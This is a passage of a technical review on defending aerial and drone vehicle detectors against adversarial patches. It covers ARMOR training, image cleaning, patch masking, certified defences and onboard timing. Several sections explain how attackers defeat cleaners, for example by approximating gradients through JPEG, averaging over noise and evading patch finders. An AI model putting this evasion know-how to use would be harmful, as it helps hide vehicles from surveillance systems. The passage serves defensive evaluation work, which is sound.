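The second phase forces the detector to recognise a car without seeing the road, the kerb or neighbouring vehicles, and with part of the roof covered. It needs no extra labels because the boxes already mark what to keep. However, anything that isn't black in these images must be a car, and a detector that learned this rule would report cars all over an ordinary image. The third phase corrects this by showing the detector backgrounds without cars. In operation, the detector processes ordinary images, so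 the defence doesn't slow it down.

Upright boxes leave some of the background in place. A car 45 pixels long and 18 wide, standing at 45 degrees, has an upright box about 45 pixels wide and high, and 59% of that box is ground. Oriented boxes would allow a tighter mask, but nobody seems to have tried this.

Wang and colleagues explain ARMOR with the theory that realistic images vary in relatively few ways, which together form a "manifold". Earlier methods trained on attacks within this realistic range, but needed a large generative model to find the range. ARMOR replaces the generative model with masking and the attacks with random patches. As evidence for the theory, they estimated how many independent ways the detector's features vary, and found 1.64 for ARMOR and 1.74 for the undefended detector. The difference is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.54 and 0.57. The undefended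 detector had also never trained on the street, so ordinary fine-tuning might have produced the same change. This is weak evidence for the explanation, though the method may still work well.

### What each phase adds

Wang and colleagues also trained versions of the detector with some parts of ARMOR left out. The scores are the mean confidence for real cars in the 63 test images. The transfer patch was made using the undefended detector, and each adaptive patch was made using the version under test.

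| Training | No patch | Transfer patch | Adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| With simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| With weather and random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| The same, then masked backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| The same, then mixed images, without the masked phase | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| All three phases (ARMOR) | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

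Training with random patches helped, but mean confidence under an adaptive patch was still only 0.25, below the usual threshold of 0.5. Masked backgrounds gave the largest gain, raising mean confidence to 0.59. Some of that gain was probably false, because the detector had become more likely to report cars everywhere. Mixed training removed most of the false alarms and kept the gain in confidence.

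It's less certain that the detector needs a training phase with masked images alone. Skipping that phase lowered confidence by 0.13 under the adaptive patch but raised it by 0.05 under the transfer patch. In the stress tests, starting the attack from a random pattern lowered ARMOR's confidence slightly more than skipping the phase did. A fair comparison would attack each version from several starting patterns and use its lowest score.

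The table also doesn't include a version with masked backgrounds and no random patches. Masking may work only because the detector has to recognise a partly covered car, or it may provide most of the protection by itself.

Another weakness of the adaptive attack was that Wang and colleagues first computed the patch partly on images with blacked-out backgrounds, which the detector never processes in operation. Using only ordinary images lowered ARMOR's confidence to 0.57. ARMOR's lowest score in the stress tests, 0.48, was still well above the 0.14 to 0.30 that the other defences scored under the original attack, including randomized smoothing and the image-cleaning methods PAD and SHIELD.

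### A car park, bad weather and patches on the ground

A fixed camera makes the task easier because the background hardly changes. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 541 pictures that a moving drone took of a crowded car park. The images probably come from the work of Du and colleagues, although that study lists 565. These are the mean confidences:

| Detector | No patch | Random patch | Transfer patch | Adaptive patch |
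|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| ARMOR | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

ARMOR and plain fine-tuning both did better here than on the street, but ARMOR's lead under the adaptive patch shrank from 0.48 to 0.28. The lead still matters at a threshold of 0.5, where ARMOR would miss about 13% of the patched cars and the fine-tuned detector about 61% if the scores were normally distributed with the reported spread.

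In the car park, random patches barely affected the fine-tuned detector, while the adaptive patch more than halved its confidence, so the computed pattern caused most of the drop. ARMOR resisted the adaptive patch even though it was trained only on random patterns. Random patches and masking must therefore do more than get the detector used to something on the roof.

Simulated weather in the street images lowered ARMOR's confidence to 0.85 without a patch and 0.54 with an adaptive one. The fine-tuned detector scored about 0.35 under attack in bad weather, compared with 0.14 in the ordinary images, presumably because the weather disturbed the patch as well as the car.

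Patches on the ground around the car did less harm than patches on the roof. ARMOR scored 0.78 against a ground patch that Du and colleagues had computed for the undefended detector. Wang and colleagues did not compute a ground patch against ARMOR, because this would have taken over 600 times as much computation as a roof patch. Training with black backgrounds might make a detector rely less on the ground and so resist such patches, but a ground patch computed against ARMOR might also do much more harm than the one tested.

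### Printed patches and moving cars

ARMOR kept its advantage over the fine-tuned detector when the transfer patch was printed. Its mean confidence was 0.75 with the printed patch and 0.73 when the patch was edited into images, while the fine-tuned detector scored 0.38 and 0.36. For both detectors, the edited images predicted the printed result well.

ARMOR's main drawback was its lower score on unpatched moving cars. In the motion-blur test, it scored 0.65 without a patch, compared with 0.95 for plain fine-tuning. Given the reported spread of ARMOR's scores, roughly 29% of unpatched cars would fall below a threshold of 0.5. With a printed patch, ARMOR scored 0.59 and plain fine-tuning scored 0.23. Wang and colleagues used model cars for this test because driving fast through a small site would have been dangerous.

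Which detector is better then depends on how many cars carry patches. If the share is a, the mean confidence over all the cars is

$$0.65-0.06a \;\text{ for ARMOR,}\qquad 0.95-0.72a \;\text{ for plain fine-tuning}$$

ARMOR does better overall only if more than 45% of the moving cars carry a patch. For the real cars in the side street, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 10%. An operator looking for one hidden vehicle might still prefer ARMOR, but someone counting traffic would lose accuracy every day to guard against a rare attack.

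Wang and colleagues suspect that ARMOR does badly because its training concentrates on how cars look, and blur changes this. A detector that also uses the road has other evidence when the car looks wrong. Adding motion blur to the cars in all three phases would be an easy way to test this explanation, and might recover some of the lost accuracy.

### Whether adversarial training needs more images

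Wang and colleagues also tried adversarial training by fine-tuning, including Zhang and Wang's method. They report that it was highly unstable and gave bad results in every setting, but they provide no figures. A shortage of images is a plausible reason. PBCAT used 118,287 training photographs, about 150 times as many as ARMOR.

The starting weights could be just as important. PBCAT started with an adversarially trained backbone, and Li, Chen and Hu found that much of a detector's robustness comes from such a backbone, provided the learning rate is low. The ARMOR study doesn't report trying this combination. It mentions that robust pre-trained models may be unavailable, especially for detection, but robust ImageNet classifiers are public and PBCAT used one.

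The infrared study suggests that a few hundred or a thousand images can be enough to train against optimized patches. Strack and colleagues computed a new patch only once every 15 epochs (passes through the training set) and kept the old ones for later training. The detector therefore trained on a slowly growing collection of patches, which may be more stable than computing a new attack at every step. There seems to be no similar result for small sets of aerial images.

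### Other patch training on aerial images

Most other aerial studies combine training with another defense, so their scores don't show how much the training helped. *A Cascade Defense Method for Multidomain Adversarial Attacks under Remote Sensing Detection* (2022) erased random parts of the training images, which resembles training with random patches, but its detector also located each patch, removed it and filled the gap. Under attack, the detector lost only about 2% of its AP at an IoU threshold of 0.6, and the random erasing mainly made up for accuracy lost to the filling. *Adversarial Defense in Aerial Detection* (Chen, 2023) likewise combines robustness training with a separate pipeline that adapts to the weather. *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) treats a patch on a drone image as an obstruction to remove. Like ARMOR, it never trains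 on adversarial patches, but it leaves the detector unchanged.

The closest aerial counterpart with optimized patches is Ad_YOLO+. Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation*, computed patches on VisDrone's drone images and pasted them over objects, covering 30% of each bounding box. They trained YOLOv5x on these images and COCO photographs, with four clean images for every attacked one. Like the infrared detector, Ad_YOLO+ learned to report patches as a separate class. In simulated tracking, it reached an AP50 of 71.4%, compared with 8.8% for an undefended YOLOv5s.

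This comparison overstates the benefit of the training, because YOLOv5x is a much larger network than YOLOv5s. The training images also stay the same as the detector learns, so a new patch computed against the finished detector could do more damage. Gu and colleagues call their attack adaptive, but they mean that the patch follows the object and changes size with it. Ad_YOLO+ also doesn't show what is possible with a few hundred images, because its training set includes all of COCO.

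### How far ARMOR's results reach

All of ARMOR's tests involve only cars, and nearly all of the detailed ones use 63 pictures from a single fixed camera. The same parked cars may appear in the training and test pictures, which could inflate the results. The labels could also inflate them. Du and colleagues, who collected the street images, labelled them by running their own detector and deleting its false alarms by hand. If ARMOR's tests used those labels, the tests leave out every car that detector missed, and those are likely the hardest to find.

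Wang and colleagues also ran all the attacks on ARMOR themselves, and always tried to hide cars. They did not test whether a patch can make the detector report cars that aren't there. Li, Zhu and colleagues warn that if the patch always lies in the same place, a detector may learn to use it as a clue to the position of the box, which is why PBCAT moves it around. ARMOR always puts it at the centre. A detector trained this way might treat a patterned sheet as a sign of a car, and an attacker could then lay sheets in an empty car park to fill it with false detections. Testers can check for this by pasting random and computed patches onto empty ground and counting the false alarms.

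## Cleaning the image before detection, and attacks that expect it

Purification means cleaning an image of suspected adversarial changes before detection. It appeals to operators who cannot retrain their detector, for example because a supplier delivers it as a closed product. But a cleaner cannot reliably tell adversarial changes from real detail of the same size, so it removes some of both, including the kind of detail that makes up most of a small object. Researchers have tested most cleaners for overhead images only against attackers who did not know the cleaner was there.

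### Compression and filtering

The simplest cleaning methods smooth the image. An averaging filter replaces each pixel with the mean of the 3 by 3 block around it. This shrinks the changes in the checkerboard attack described earlier from 8 to less than 1. It also weakens real detail, so a one-pixel object that is 90 levels brighter than the road ends up only 10 levels brighter.

A median filter takes the middle value of the nine instead. This erases any object of 2 by 2 pixels, because it fills at most four of the nine. A car measures about 6 by 2 pixels in a satellite image with 0.8-metre pixels, and the filter shortens it by one pixel at each end. Even in an unattacked image, a tight box around what remains has an IoU of only 0.67 with the true box.

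JPEG compression splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength c of each pattern to a multiple of a step q:

$$\hat{c} = q\cdot\mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks, describes each block as a sum of patterns, and rounds each pattern's strength to a multiple of a step size. With a step of 16, an attack that raises a pattern's strength from 1 to 6 has no effect, because both values round to 0, but raising it from 1 to 9 becomes a change of 16, because 9 rounds to 16. JPEG usually rounds fine patterns most coarsely, so it works best against fine-grained perturbations. But the outline of a 6-pixel car, which can fit inside a single block, also depends on fine patterns, so the rounding can damage it. JPEG also commonly stores colour at half the resolution, which can mix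 the colour of a car two pixels wide with that of the road.

Smooth, broad changes, such as the computed fog described earlier, pass through all these filters.

### Learned denoisers

A learned denoiser is a network that reconstructs the clean image from an attacked one. The developer attacks a set of clean images, then trains the network to reduce the difference between its output and the originals. It can remove coarser patterns than a filter can, if they resemble the patterns it was trained on.

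This kind of training does little to protect small objects. A car of 12 pixels makes up about 0.001% of a 1,024 by 1,024 tile, so blurring it into the road barely raises the denoiser's loss. Adding a loss on the detector's output for the cleaned image should help, because it directly penalises a missed car.

Sun, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection*, trained a denoiser against computed clouds. Salient object detection marks the pixels of whatever stands out in an image, such as a ship or a building, without drawing boxes. The attack starts from simulated cloud and adjusts its density M and the image's exposure E at every pixel:

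$$\hat{I} = I\odot E\odot(1-M)+M$$

Here I is the clean image, with values from 0 to 1. The attacker can change the cloud density by 0.03, about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the exposure by 0.06. A second network penalises clouds that look artificial.

The denoiser, DefenseNet, learned to recover the clean image from images with these clouds and from copies with extra random variation. The researchers also built a version on FFA-Net, an existing haze-removal network. They tested both on 600 satellite images from the EORSSD dataset and reported F-measures, which combine precision and recall over pixels and run from 0 to 1. On cloudless images the undefended network scored 0.905. VMI-FGSM is a multi-step attack designed to transfer between networks.

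| Cloudy test images | No cleaning | JPEG | DefenseNet | DefenseNet on FFA-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.825 | 0.791 | 0.775 | 0.832 |
| Adversarial cloud | 0.257 | 0.623 | 0.823 | 0.818 |
| PGD, budget of 8 | 0.138 | 0.521 | 0.724 | 0.778 |
| VMI-FGSM, budget of 8 | 0.133 | 0.271 | 0.327 | 0.534 |

DefenseNet removes almost all of the effect of the attack it was trained on but is much less effective against VMI-FGSM. It also does worse on ordinary cloud than on adversarial cloud, presumably because it was trained only on adversarial cloud. The FFA-Net version avoids this problem.

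Sun, Fu and colleagues call the test with adversarial clouds a white-box defence, but by this they mean that DefenseNet had trained on this attack. The attacker computed every perturbation on the undefended network, without accounting for DefenseNet. All images were only 256 by 256 pixels, and pixel scores are weak evidence of whether a detector would still find each small vehicle.

Most other learned cleaners for overhead images protect scene classifiers. *Adversarial Defense Method Based on Latent Representation Guidance for Remote Sensing Image* trains its cleaner only on clean images so that it isn't tied to one attack. *Dual-Domain Adversarial Purification for Robust Remote Sensing Scene Classification* argues that cleaning only the pixels may leave traces of the attack that grow as they pass through the network. *Improving adversarial robustness in remote sensing* (2026) instead cleans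 the classifier's features, and reports good results on three datasets against known and unknown attacks. Cleaning features requires changing the network, so an operator can't do this with a closed detector.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. To clean a suspect image, the operator adds a moderate amount of noise to it, then has the model remove the noise. The model has learned only what clean images look like, so it should restore the lost detail without restoring the perturbation.

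Yu, Ghamisi and Xu (2023), in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models*, call their version UAD-RS. It adds the noise in a single calculation:

$$x_T = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,x_{\text{adv}}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\;\epsilon$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked image, ϵ is random noise and T is the noise level. As T rises, $\bar\alpha_T$ falls from 1 towards 0, so less of the image remains. The model then removes the noise in T steps. UAD-RS tries levels from 10 to 120 on 100 attacked images and picks the level at which the classifier's features for the cleaned images are closest to its features for unattacked ones.

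The choice of level determines which objects survive. With the usual noise schedule, levels of 10, 50 and 120 correspond to random changes of about 6, 22 and 52 on the 0 to 255 scale. A shape of n pixels that differs from its background by c stands out from noise of size σ by roughly

$$r = \frac{c\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

and below about 3 a denoiser can easily mistake it for chance. A 12-pixel car that is 40 levels brighter than the road has an r of 6.3 at level 50 but only 2.7 at level 120, where the model may replace it with plausible road. An isolated change of 8 to one pixel has an r of 0.4 even at level 50, so it disappears. But if the attacker shifts a whole block of 32 by 32 pixels by 8, r is 11.6 at level 50 and 4.9 at level 120. A broad, faint attack can therefore survive cleaning that erases a car.

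Yu and colleagues tested UAD-RS on scene classification and segmentation. These are a ResNet-18 classifier's accuracies on UCM and AID, where it scored 96.4% on clean images. IFGSM is the multi-step form of FGSM, CW also uses the network's gradients, and Mixup is a transfer attack.

| Attack | UCM, no cleaning | UCM, UAD-RS | AID, no cleaning | AID, UAD-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33.9% | 78.0% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
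| IFGSM | 0.0% | 66.5% | 0.0% | 56.4% |
| CW | 0.0% | 66.9% | 0.0% | 57.3% |
| Mixup | 3.6% | 49.0% | 0.1% | 34.5% |

These are large gains, especially since one UAD-RS model per dataset handled every attack. But PSGAN, which combines a generative cleaner with adversarial training, beat UAD-RS on five of the seven attacks on this classifier with AID, and its lead on FGSM was 14 points.

In segmentation, the CW attack cut one network's accuracy on aerial images of Vaihingen from 83.6% to 59.2%, and cleaning with UAD-RS raised it to 77.8%. UAD-RS helped less on satellite images of Zurich, where the same network's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.6% under attack and recovered to 67.0%. On Zurich images attacked with Mixup, it lowered accuracy from 54.9% to 53.1%. The researchers suggest that very bright pixels in the Zurich images make the added noise, and hence the cleaning, uneven. The Zurich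 figures for TGDN, a learned denoiser used for comparison, are unreliable because they repeat the Vaihingen figures digit for digit, and one of them is higher than the network's accuracy on clean Zurich images.

UAD-RS also needs a model trained on similar terrain. When Yu and colleagues trained it on UCM and used it on AID, ResNet-18 lost another 8 to 19 points under attack. The noise-level search also assumes that the operator already has a batch of images attacked in the same way. In practice, most incoming images are unattacked, and the paper doesn't report accuracy on such images after cleaning, which an operator would want to know first.

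This takes a lot of computation. At level 50, each tile needs 50 passes through the denoising network, so a satellite scene of 1,200 tiles needs 60,000 passes. The search for the best level adds another 78,000 passes on its 100 test images.

UAD-RS seems to have no published results on object detection. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026) still lists it among defences for classification and segmentation. As with robust training, a scene classifier's accuracy after cleaning is a poor guide to how well a detector would do.

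### Rejecting suspicious images

An operator can also set an image aside instead of cleaning it. *Lie to Me* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) presents a soft-threshold defence for scene classifiers. It derives thresholds by comparing the classifier's confidence on clean and attacked images. Each class has its own threshold because attacks push images towards some classes more than others. An image on the wrong side of its threshold counts as adversarial.

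This leaves clean pixels untouched, which suits small objects, but it doesn't transfer easily to detectors. A scene classifier always gives an answer whose confidence can be checked, whereas a detector gives no box, and so no confidence, for a ship that an attack has hidden. An attacker who knows the thresholds can also keep adjusting the image until the confidence looks normal.

### Finding and masking a patch

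A printed patch is too large and too strongly coloured for most filters to remove, so other methods try to locate it and black it out or fill it in. Wang and colleagues describe several. SAC trains a network to recognise patches, but fails if the attacker designs a patch the network doesn't recognise. Jedi looks for areas with unusually high entropy, meaning disordered pixel values, which requires setting a threshold. PAD needs no example patches. It looks for areas that share little information with their surroundings and respond differently to compression, and can use SAM, a general segmentation model, to sharpen the edges of the areas it finds.

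Masking errors matter more when objects are small. Suppose a car measuring 45 by 18 pixels has a 12 by 8 pixel patch on its roof. An exact mask covers 12% of the car, but one that extends 4 pixels too far on every side covers 40%. At satellite resolution the patch may be only 3 pixels wide, and measuring entropy or compression over such a small area provides little evidence of a patch. The method can also mistake the target for the patch, since a lone aircraft on plain concrete also shares little information with its surroundings.

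The ARMOR study tested PAD on its side-street images, along with SHIELD, which uses JPEG compression, and randomized smoothing, which combines detections from many noisy copies of the image. All of them used the same fine-tuned YOLOv3 as their detector. These are the mean confidences for real cars:

| Added to the fine-tuned detector | No patch | Transfer patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.96 | 0.36 |
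| SHIELD | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| PAD | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| PAD with SAM | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.91 | 0.31 |

None of them reaches the usual threshold of 0.5. PAD's results vary widely around the mean, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so it probably restored detection of some cars and did nothing for others. In one image with two patched cars, PAD with SAM found only one of the patches, and the detector missed that car even after PAD had masked the patch. Wang and colleagues suspect that nearby construction sites and the patch's smoothness made it look relatively normal. SHIELD did well against random patches, whose sharp pixel noise JPEG removes, but the attacker had smoothed the adversarial patch so that it would survive printing and a low-resolution camera. The smoothing defense did badly even against a random patch, at 0.46.

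Under a stronger patch, the fine-tuned detector and the versions with cleaning scored between 0.14 and 0.30. The researchers call this patch defence-aware, but for PAD, SHIELD and smoothing they computed it on the fine-tuned detector alone, using the detector's weights and ignoring the cleaning. They did compute patches directly against ARMOR. Attacking through each of the other cleaners could lower their scores further, so the reported results, if anything, overstate how well these three methods work.

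### Attacking through the cleaner

A fair test treats the cleaner g and the detector f as one system and runs PGD on the loss of f(g(x)). This needs no special technique when the cleaner is a learned denoiser, which just adds a few differentiable layers. Other cleaners block or scramble the gradient, and can look strong only because of this.

JPEG compression is the standard example of a defence that blocks gradients. If a pattern's strength moves from 3 to 4, the rounded value stays at 0, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to follow. The attacker can avoid this by compressing the image as usual on the forward pass and computing the backward pass as if compression had changed nothing. The approximation works because a cleaner's output has to resemble its input. Wang and colleagues note that attackers who knew about the defence have already broken both JPEG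 and quilting, which rebuilds an image from pieces of clean ones.

Diffusion and smoothing scramble the gradient with fresh noise, so the attacker averages it over m runs, as against any randomised defence:

$$\hat{\nabla} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x,r_j)),\,y\big)$$

where $r_j$ is the noise in run j. Suppose the gradient at a pixel averages +0.02 but varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.08. A single run gives the wrong sign about 40% of the time, so most of each PGD step is wasted. The average of 64 runs gives the wrong sign only about 2% of the time.

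This means a fair test of a diffusion cleaner takes a lot of computation. With 20 PGD steps, 64 runs per step and 50 denoising passes per run, one image takes 64,000 passes, not counting the gradients, so the tester should first use a small sample to choose the number of runs. Replaying the attack computed on the detector alone is again a useful check, because it should do less damage than the attack computed through the cleaner.

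To evade a method that masks patches, the attacker adds a second term to the patch's loss that penalises the feature the method uses to find them. Jedi uses disorder, and PAD uses contrast with the surroundings. This term may make the patch worse at hiding the car, which is the real benefit of the defence. An attacker could also trigger the masking deliberately, for example by placing an odd pattern where the mask will spread over the car.

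None of the studies described here tested UAD-RS, DefenseNet or the cleaners in the ARMOR study in this way. The scores for these defenses measure how well they stop an attacker who doesn't know that the operator cleans the images.

### Defences with a guarantee

Certified defences prove that no attack of a certain kind can succeed, so their guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks were tested. Wang and colleagues consider them rare in object detection and discuss two, median smoothing and ObjectSeeker.

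Median smoothing is the version of randomized smoothing that the ARMOR study used. It runs the detector on many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and takes the median of every output, such as the position of a box's left edge. If an attacker changes the image by a total amount R, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared changes, the new median has to lie between two percentiles of the outputs for the clean image:

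$$\Phi(-R/\sigma)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi(R/\sigma)$$

Here σ is the size of the noise and Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability. When R equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the left edge is at pixel 100 at the 16th percentile and pixel 103 at the 84th, no attack of this size can move the median edge outside that range.

The guarantee covers only very small changes. With noise of σ = 25, an R of 25 allows a change of only 0.9 to each of the 768 colour values in a car 16 pixels square. Changing each value by 8 gives an R of 222, almost nine times σ, which makes the percentiles too extreme for the guarantee to be useful. Raising the noise extends the guarantee but hides small objects, as it does in diffusion. Printed patches change pixels by far more than these amounts, so the proof doesn't cover them.

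It is also slow, taking thousands of detector runs per frame, according to Wang and colleagues. With 2,000 noisy copies of each tile, a satellite scene of 1,200 tiles takes 2.4 million runs, or nearly seven hours at 100 runs a second.

ObjectSeeker defends against patches that hide objects. It draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image and makes two masked copies for each line, one with each side blacked out. It runs the detector on every copy and pools the boxes. If the patch lies to the left of a ship, at least one copy should have the whole patch blacked out and the ship still visible. The patch's pattern then cannot affect that copy, so the defender can check on a clean image whether the detector would find the ship wherever the patch is placed.

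With 30 lines in each direction, this takes 120 extra detector runs per image, far fewer than smoothing requires. But the proof assumes one patch of limited size, and Wang and colleagues note that several patches or a large one break it. Three strips around a car, as in Du and colleagues' outdoor test, would violate the assumption.

A patch on the roof is harder to defend against than one beside the car. If it covers the middle 13 pixels of a 45-pixel car, any half of the image without the patch contains at most 16 pixels of the car's length. A box around that part has an IoU of at most 0.36, so the guarantee is only that some box touches the car. A 2-pixel patch in the middle of a 6-pixel car leaves 2 pixels at either end, and no detector is likely to recognise a car from those. The guarantee also covers only hidden objects, not false detections, and pooling boxes from 120 copies makes false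 detections more likely.

### When cleaning is worth adding

An operator who can retrain the detector should do that first. On the street images, ARMOR's training kept mean confidence at 0.73 under the transfer patch, compared with 0.48 for the best cleaner. Nobody seems to have tested whether PAD or SHIELD helps a detector trained this way. Either might, particularly if the detector also trains on cleaned images, since its training data would otherwise lack examples of black rectangles on roofs or the smooth texture of denoised roads.

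Cleaning makes the most sense against changes to the whole image, when the files come from a source the operator doesn't control, the detector is closed, and the objects are large. A ship 100 pixels long loses little detail to JPEG compression or moderate diffusion noise. For cars only a few pixels long, the operator should first run the cleaner on ordinary images and count how many more cars the detector misses. If that number is high, the cleaner isn't worth testing against attacks.

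Losses on ordinary images matter because most images are not attacked. In the cloud tests, DefenseNet lost 0.05 on unattacked images and gained 0.57 under the adversarial cloud. Average performance improves only if more than about 8% of the cloudy images carry this attack, and an attacker who knows about DefenseNet would raise that threshold. The version built on FFA-Net lost nothing on ordinary cloud, so a cleaner that also removes natural haze may be worth having even without attacks.

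An operator with enough computing time can run the detector on both the original and the cleaned image and send disagreements to an analyst. Cleaning then can't hide an object that the detector found in the original. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to hide the ship in both versions, which is harder than hiding it in one. For small vehicles, however, many disagreements would occur because cleaning removed detail the detector needed, and the analyst might soon start ignoring them.

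## Robust detection on drones and other small hardware

A drone that runs its own vehicle detector relies on a small, battery-powered computer, which is rarely fast enough to remove adversarial perturbations from every frame. Adversarial training suits drones better because the extra computation happens before the flight. But developers usually compress a detector before installing it, and the compressed version may be less robust than the one they tested.

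### The limits of an onboard computer

Many published measurements come from Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers with a built-in graphics processor. *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* (2026) lists the Jetson Orin Nano with 8 GB of memory at 7 to 15 watts, and the larger AGX Orin with 64 GB at 15 to 60 watts. Either board's memory can easily hold one detector, since the YOLOv3 in the ARMOR study takes up 241 MB and YOLOv11n, the smallest YOLOv11, only 5 MB.

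Power is a tighter limit. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) estimates that YOLOv11n uses 0.229 joules per frame on a Jetson Orin NX limited to 10 watts. Running a second detector of the same size would roughly double that.

These detectors also typically take images of only 640 by 640 pixels. Shrinking a video frame of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to fit reduces a car 60 pixels across to 10 pixels. Cutting the frame into full-resolution tiles avoids this, but it produces 24 tiles, each of which takes as long to process as the whole shrunken frame.

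Developers usually train networks with 32-bit numbers (FP32), then run them on board with 16-bit numbers (FP16) or 8-bit integers (INT8) to save time. In *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026), a fruit detector on an Orin Nano Super took 12.1 milliseconds (ms) per image with FP32 and 6.2 ms with FP16, while INT8 gave almost no further gain. INT8 can even be slower than FP16. In *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (2026), a small YOLO on an AGX Orin took 2.79 ms with FP16 and either 2.67 or 3.91 ms with INT8, depending on how the developers set up the rounding.

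### A budget of 33 milliseconds

At 30 frames a second, a detector has 33.3 ms to process each frame. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) timed several detectors on an Orin Nano with FP16. YOLOv5n took 24.1 ms, YOLOv11n 26.8 ms and YOLOv10n 31.2 ms. LAF-YOLOv10, which adds a finer feature map for small objects, scored 2.9 points more mAP than YOLOv11n but took 41.2 ms, which is too slow for 30 frames a second even without a defence.

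YOLOv11n leaves 6.5 ms for everything else, including reading the camera and resizing the image. The table compares this with the time each defence adds per frame.

| Defence | Time added per frame | Where it was measured |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ARMOR | None | Any hardware |
| Defensive frame | 0 to 5 ms | T4 and GTX 1080 Ti |
| ADAV, no patch found | 2 ms | T4 |
| Gradient smoothing | 13 ms | T4 |
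| Second YOLOv11n | 27 ms | Orin Nano |
| ADAV, patch found | 34 ms | T4 |
| JPEG compression | 109 ms | T4 |
| PatchBlock | 1,384 ms | Orin Nano |
| Randomized smoothing, 2,000 copies | About 54 seconds | Calculated for the Orin Nano |

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) is the source of the T4 figures, which were measured with YOLOv5s on dashcam video. The T4 is a server graphics card and the GTX 1080 Ti is a desktop one, so these defences would probably take longer on an Orin Nano. The time for JPEG compression seems very long and may be due more to the software than to the method.

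The defensive frame is a border of precomputed pixels around the image, meant to cancel the effect of a patch. *Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame* (2022) reports that it adds about 5.2 ms to YOLO's running time. That is a small delay, but the frame didn't help in Mu's test. Under a patch attack, the detector's mAP was 0.22 without a defence and 0.20 with the frame.

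ADAV, Mu's own method, raised mAP to 0.36 under attack and lowered it only from 0.46 to 0.44 on clean video. ADAV compares the detector's output with the output from half a second earlier and looks for a patch only if the two differ a lot. It is therefore slowest under attack, when it processes 20 frames a second on the T4, so a drone filming at 30 would have to skip a third of its frames. An attacker could deliberately slow it down with a patch that hides nothing but keeps triggering the search.

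Comparing a frame with an earlier one is also harder from the air. A drone flying at 30 km/h travels about 4 metres in half a second, or 208 pixels if each pixel covers 2 centimetres of ground. Every box moves by that much even without an attack, so the software would have to align the frames first.

In *PatchBlock*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026) designed a patch cleaner specifically for small hardware. It runs on the main processor, leaving the graphics processor free for the detector, but the system still can't run faster than its slowest part. PatchBlock takes 1.38 seconds to clean an image of 416 by 416 pixels, and about 41 new frames arrive in that time. The researchers process two to four images together, but even if four took no longer than one, the drone would get at most about 3 cleaned frames a second. On smaller images, PatchBlock took 0.32 seconds, while Jedi, one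 of the cleaners described earlier, took 1.13.

PatchBlock's results are also weak evidence for aerial use. It raised average precision from 14.28% to 92.86% on ground-level photographs of people, but these numbers would fit a test with only 14 people, where the detector found 2 without PatchBlock and 13 with it. The study reports no tests against patches designed to evade PatchBlock. PatchBlock also searches the image in blocks of 50 pixels, which are larger than many cars in drone images, so it could easily damage the car along with the patch.

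Ensembles, which combine several detectors, multiply the time and energy needed. Even two copies of YOLOv11n take 54 ms per frame. Defences with a guarantee are even less practical, since ObjectSeeker's 120 extra runs would take 3.2 seconds per frame.

An operator can allow more time per frame in some cases. The LAF-YOLOv10 paper cites 20 frames a second as the usual minimum for drones flying below 30 km/h, which allows 50 ms per frame. For parked cars, cleaning one frame every few seconds may be enough. If the drone sends its video to the ground, a larger computer there can run the slower defences.

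Adversarial training adds no computation during detection as long as it leaves the network's design unchanged. RobustDet does add computation because it mixes new kernels for every image. In *FROD*, Awais, Lyu and colleagues (2023) changed the backbone but report no extra computation during detection. They also found that inserting an adversarially trained backbone did not make a detector robust by itself. The rest of the detector needs robust training too, but this can happen on a server, so it adds nothing to the drone's workload.

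### How small detectors fare under attack

A small network has less capacity to learn both clean and attacked images, so robust training might help it less. Wang and colleagues provide the most relevant test, because they applied ARMOR's training to YOLOv11n. It has about 3 million parameters, compared with over 60 million for YOLOv3. These are the mean confidences for cars on the side street:

| Patch on the roof | No training on the street | Fine-tuned | ARMOR |
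|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Computed on YOLOv3 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

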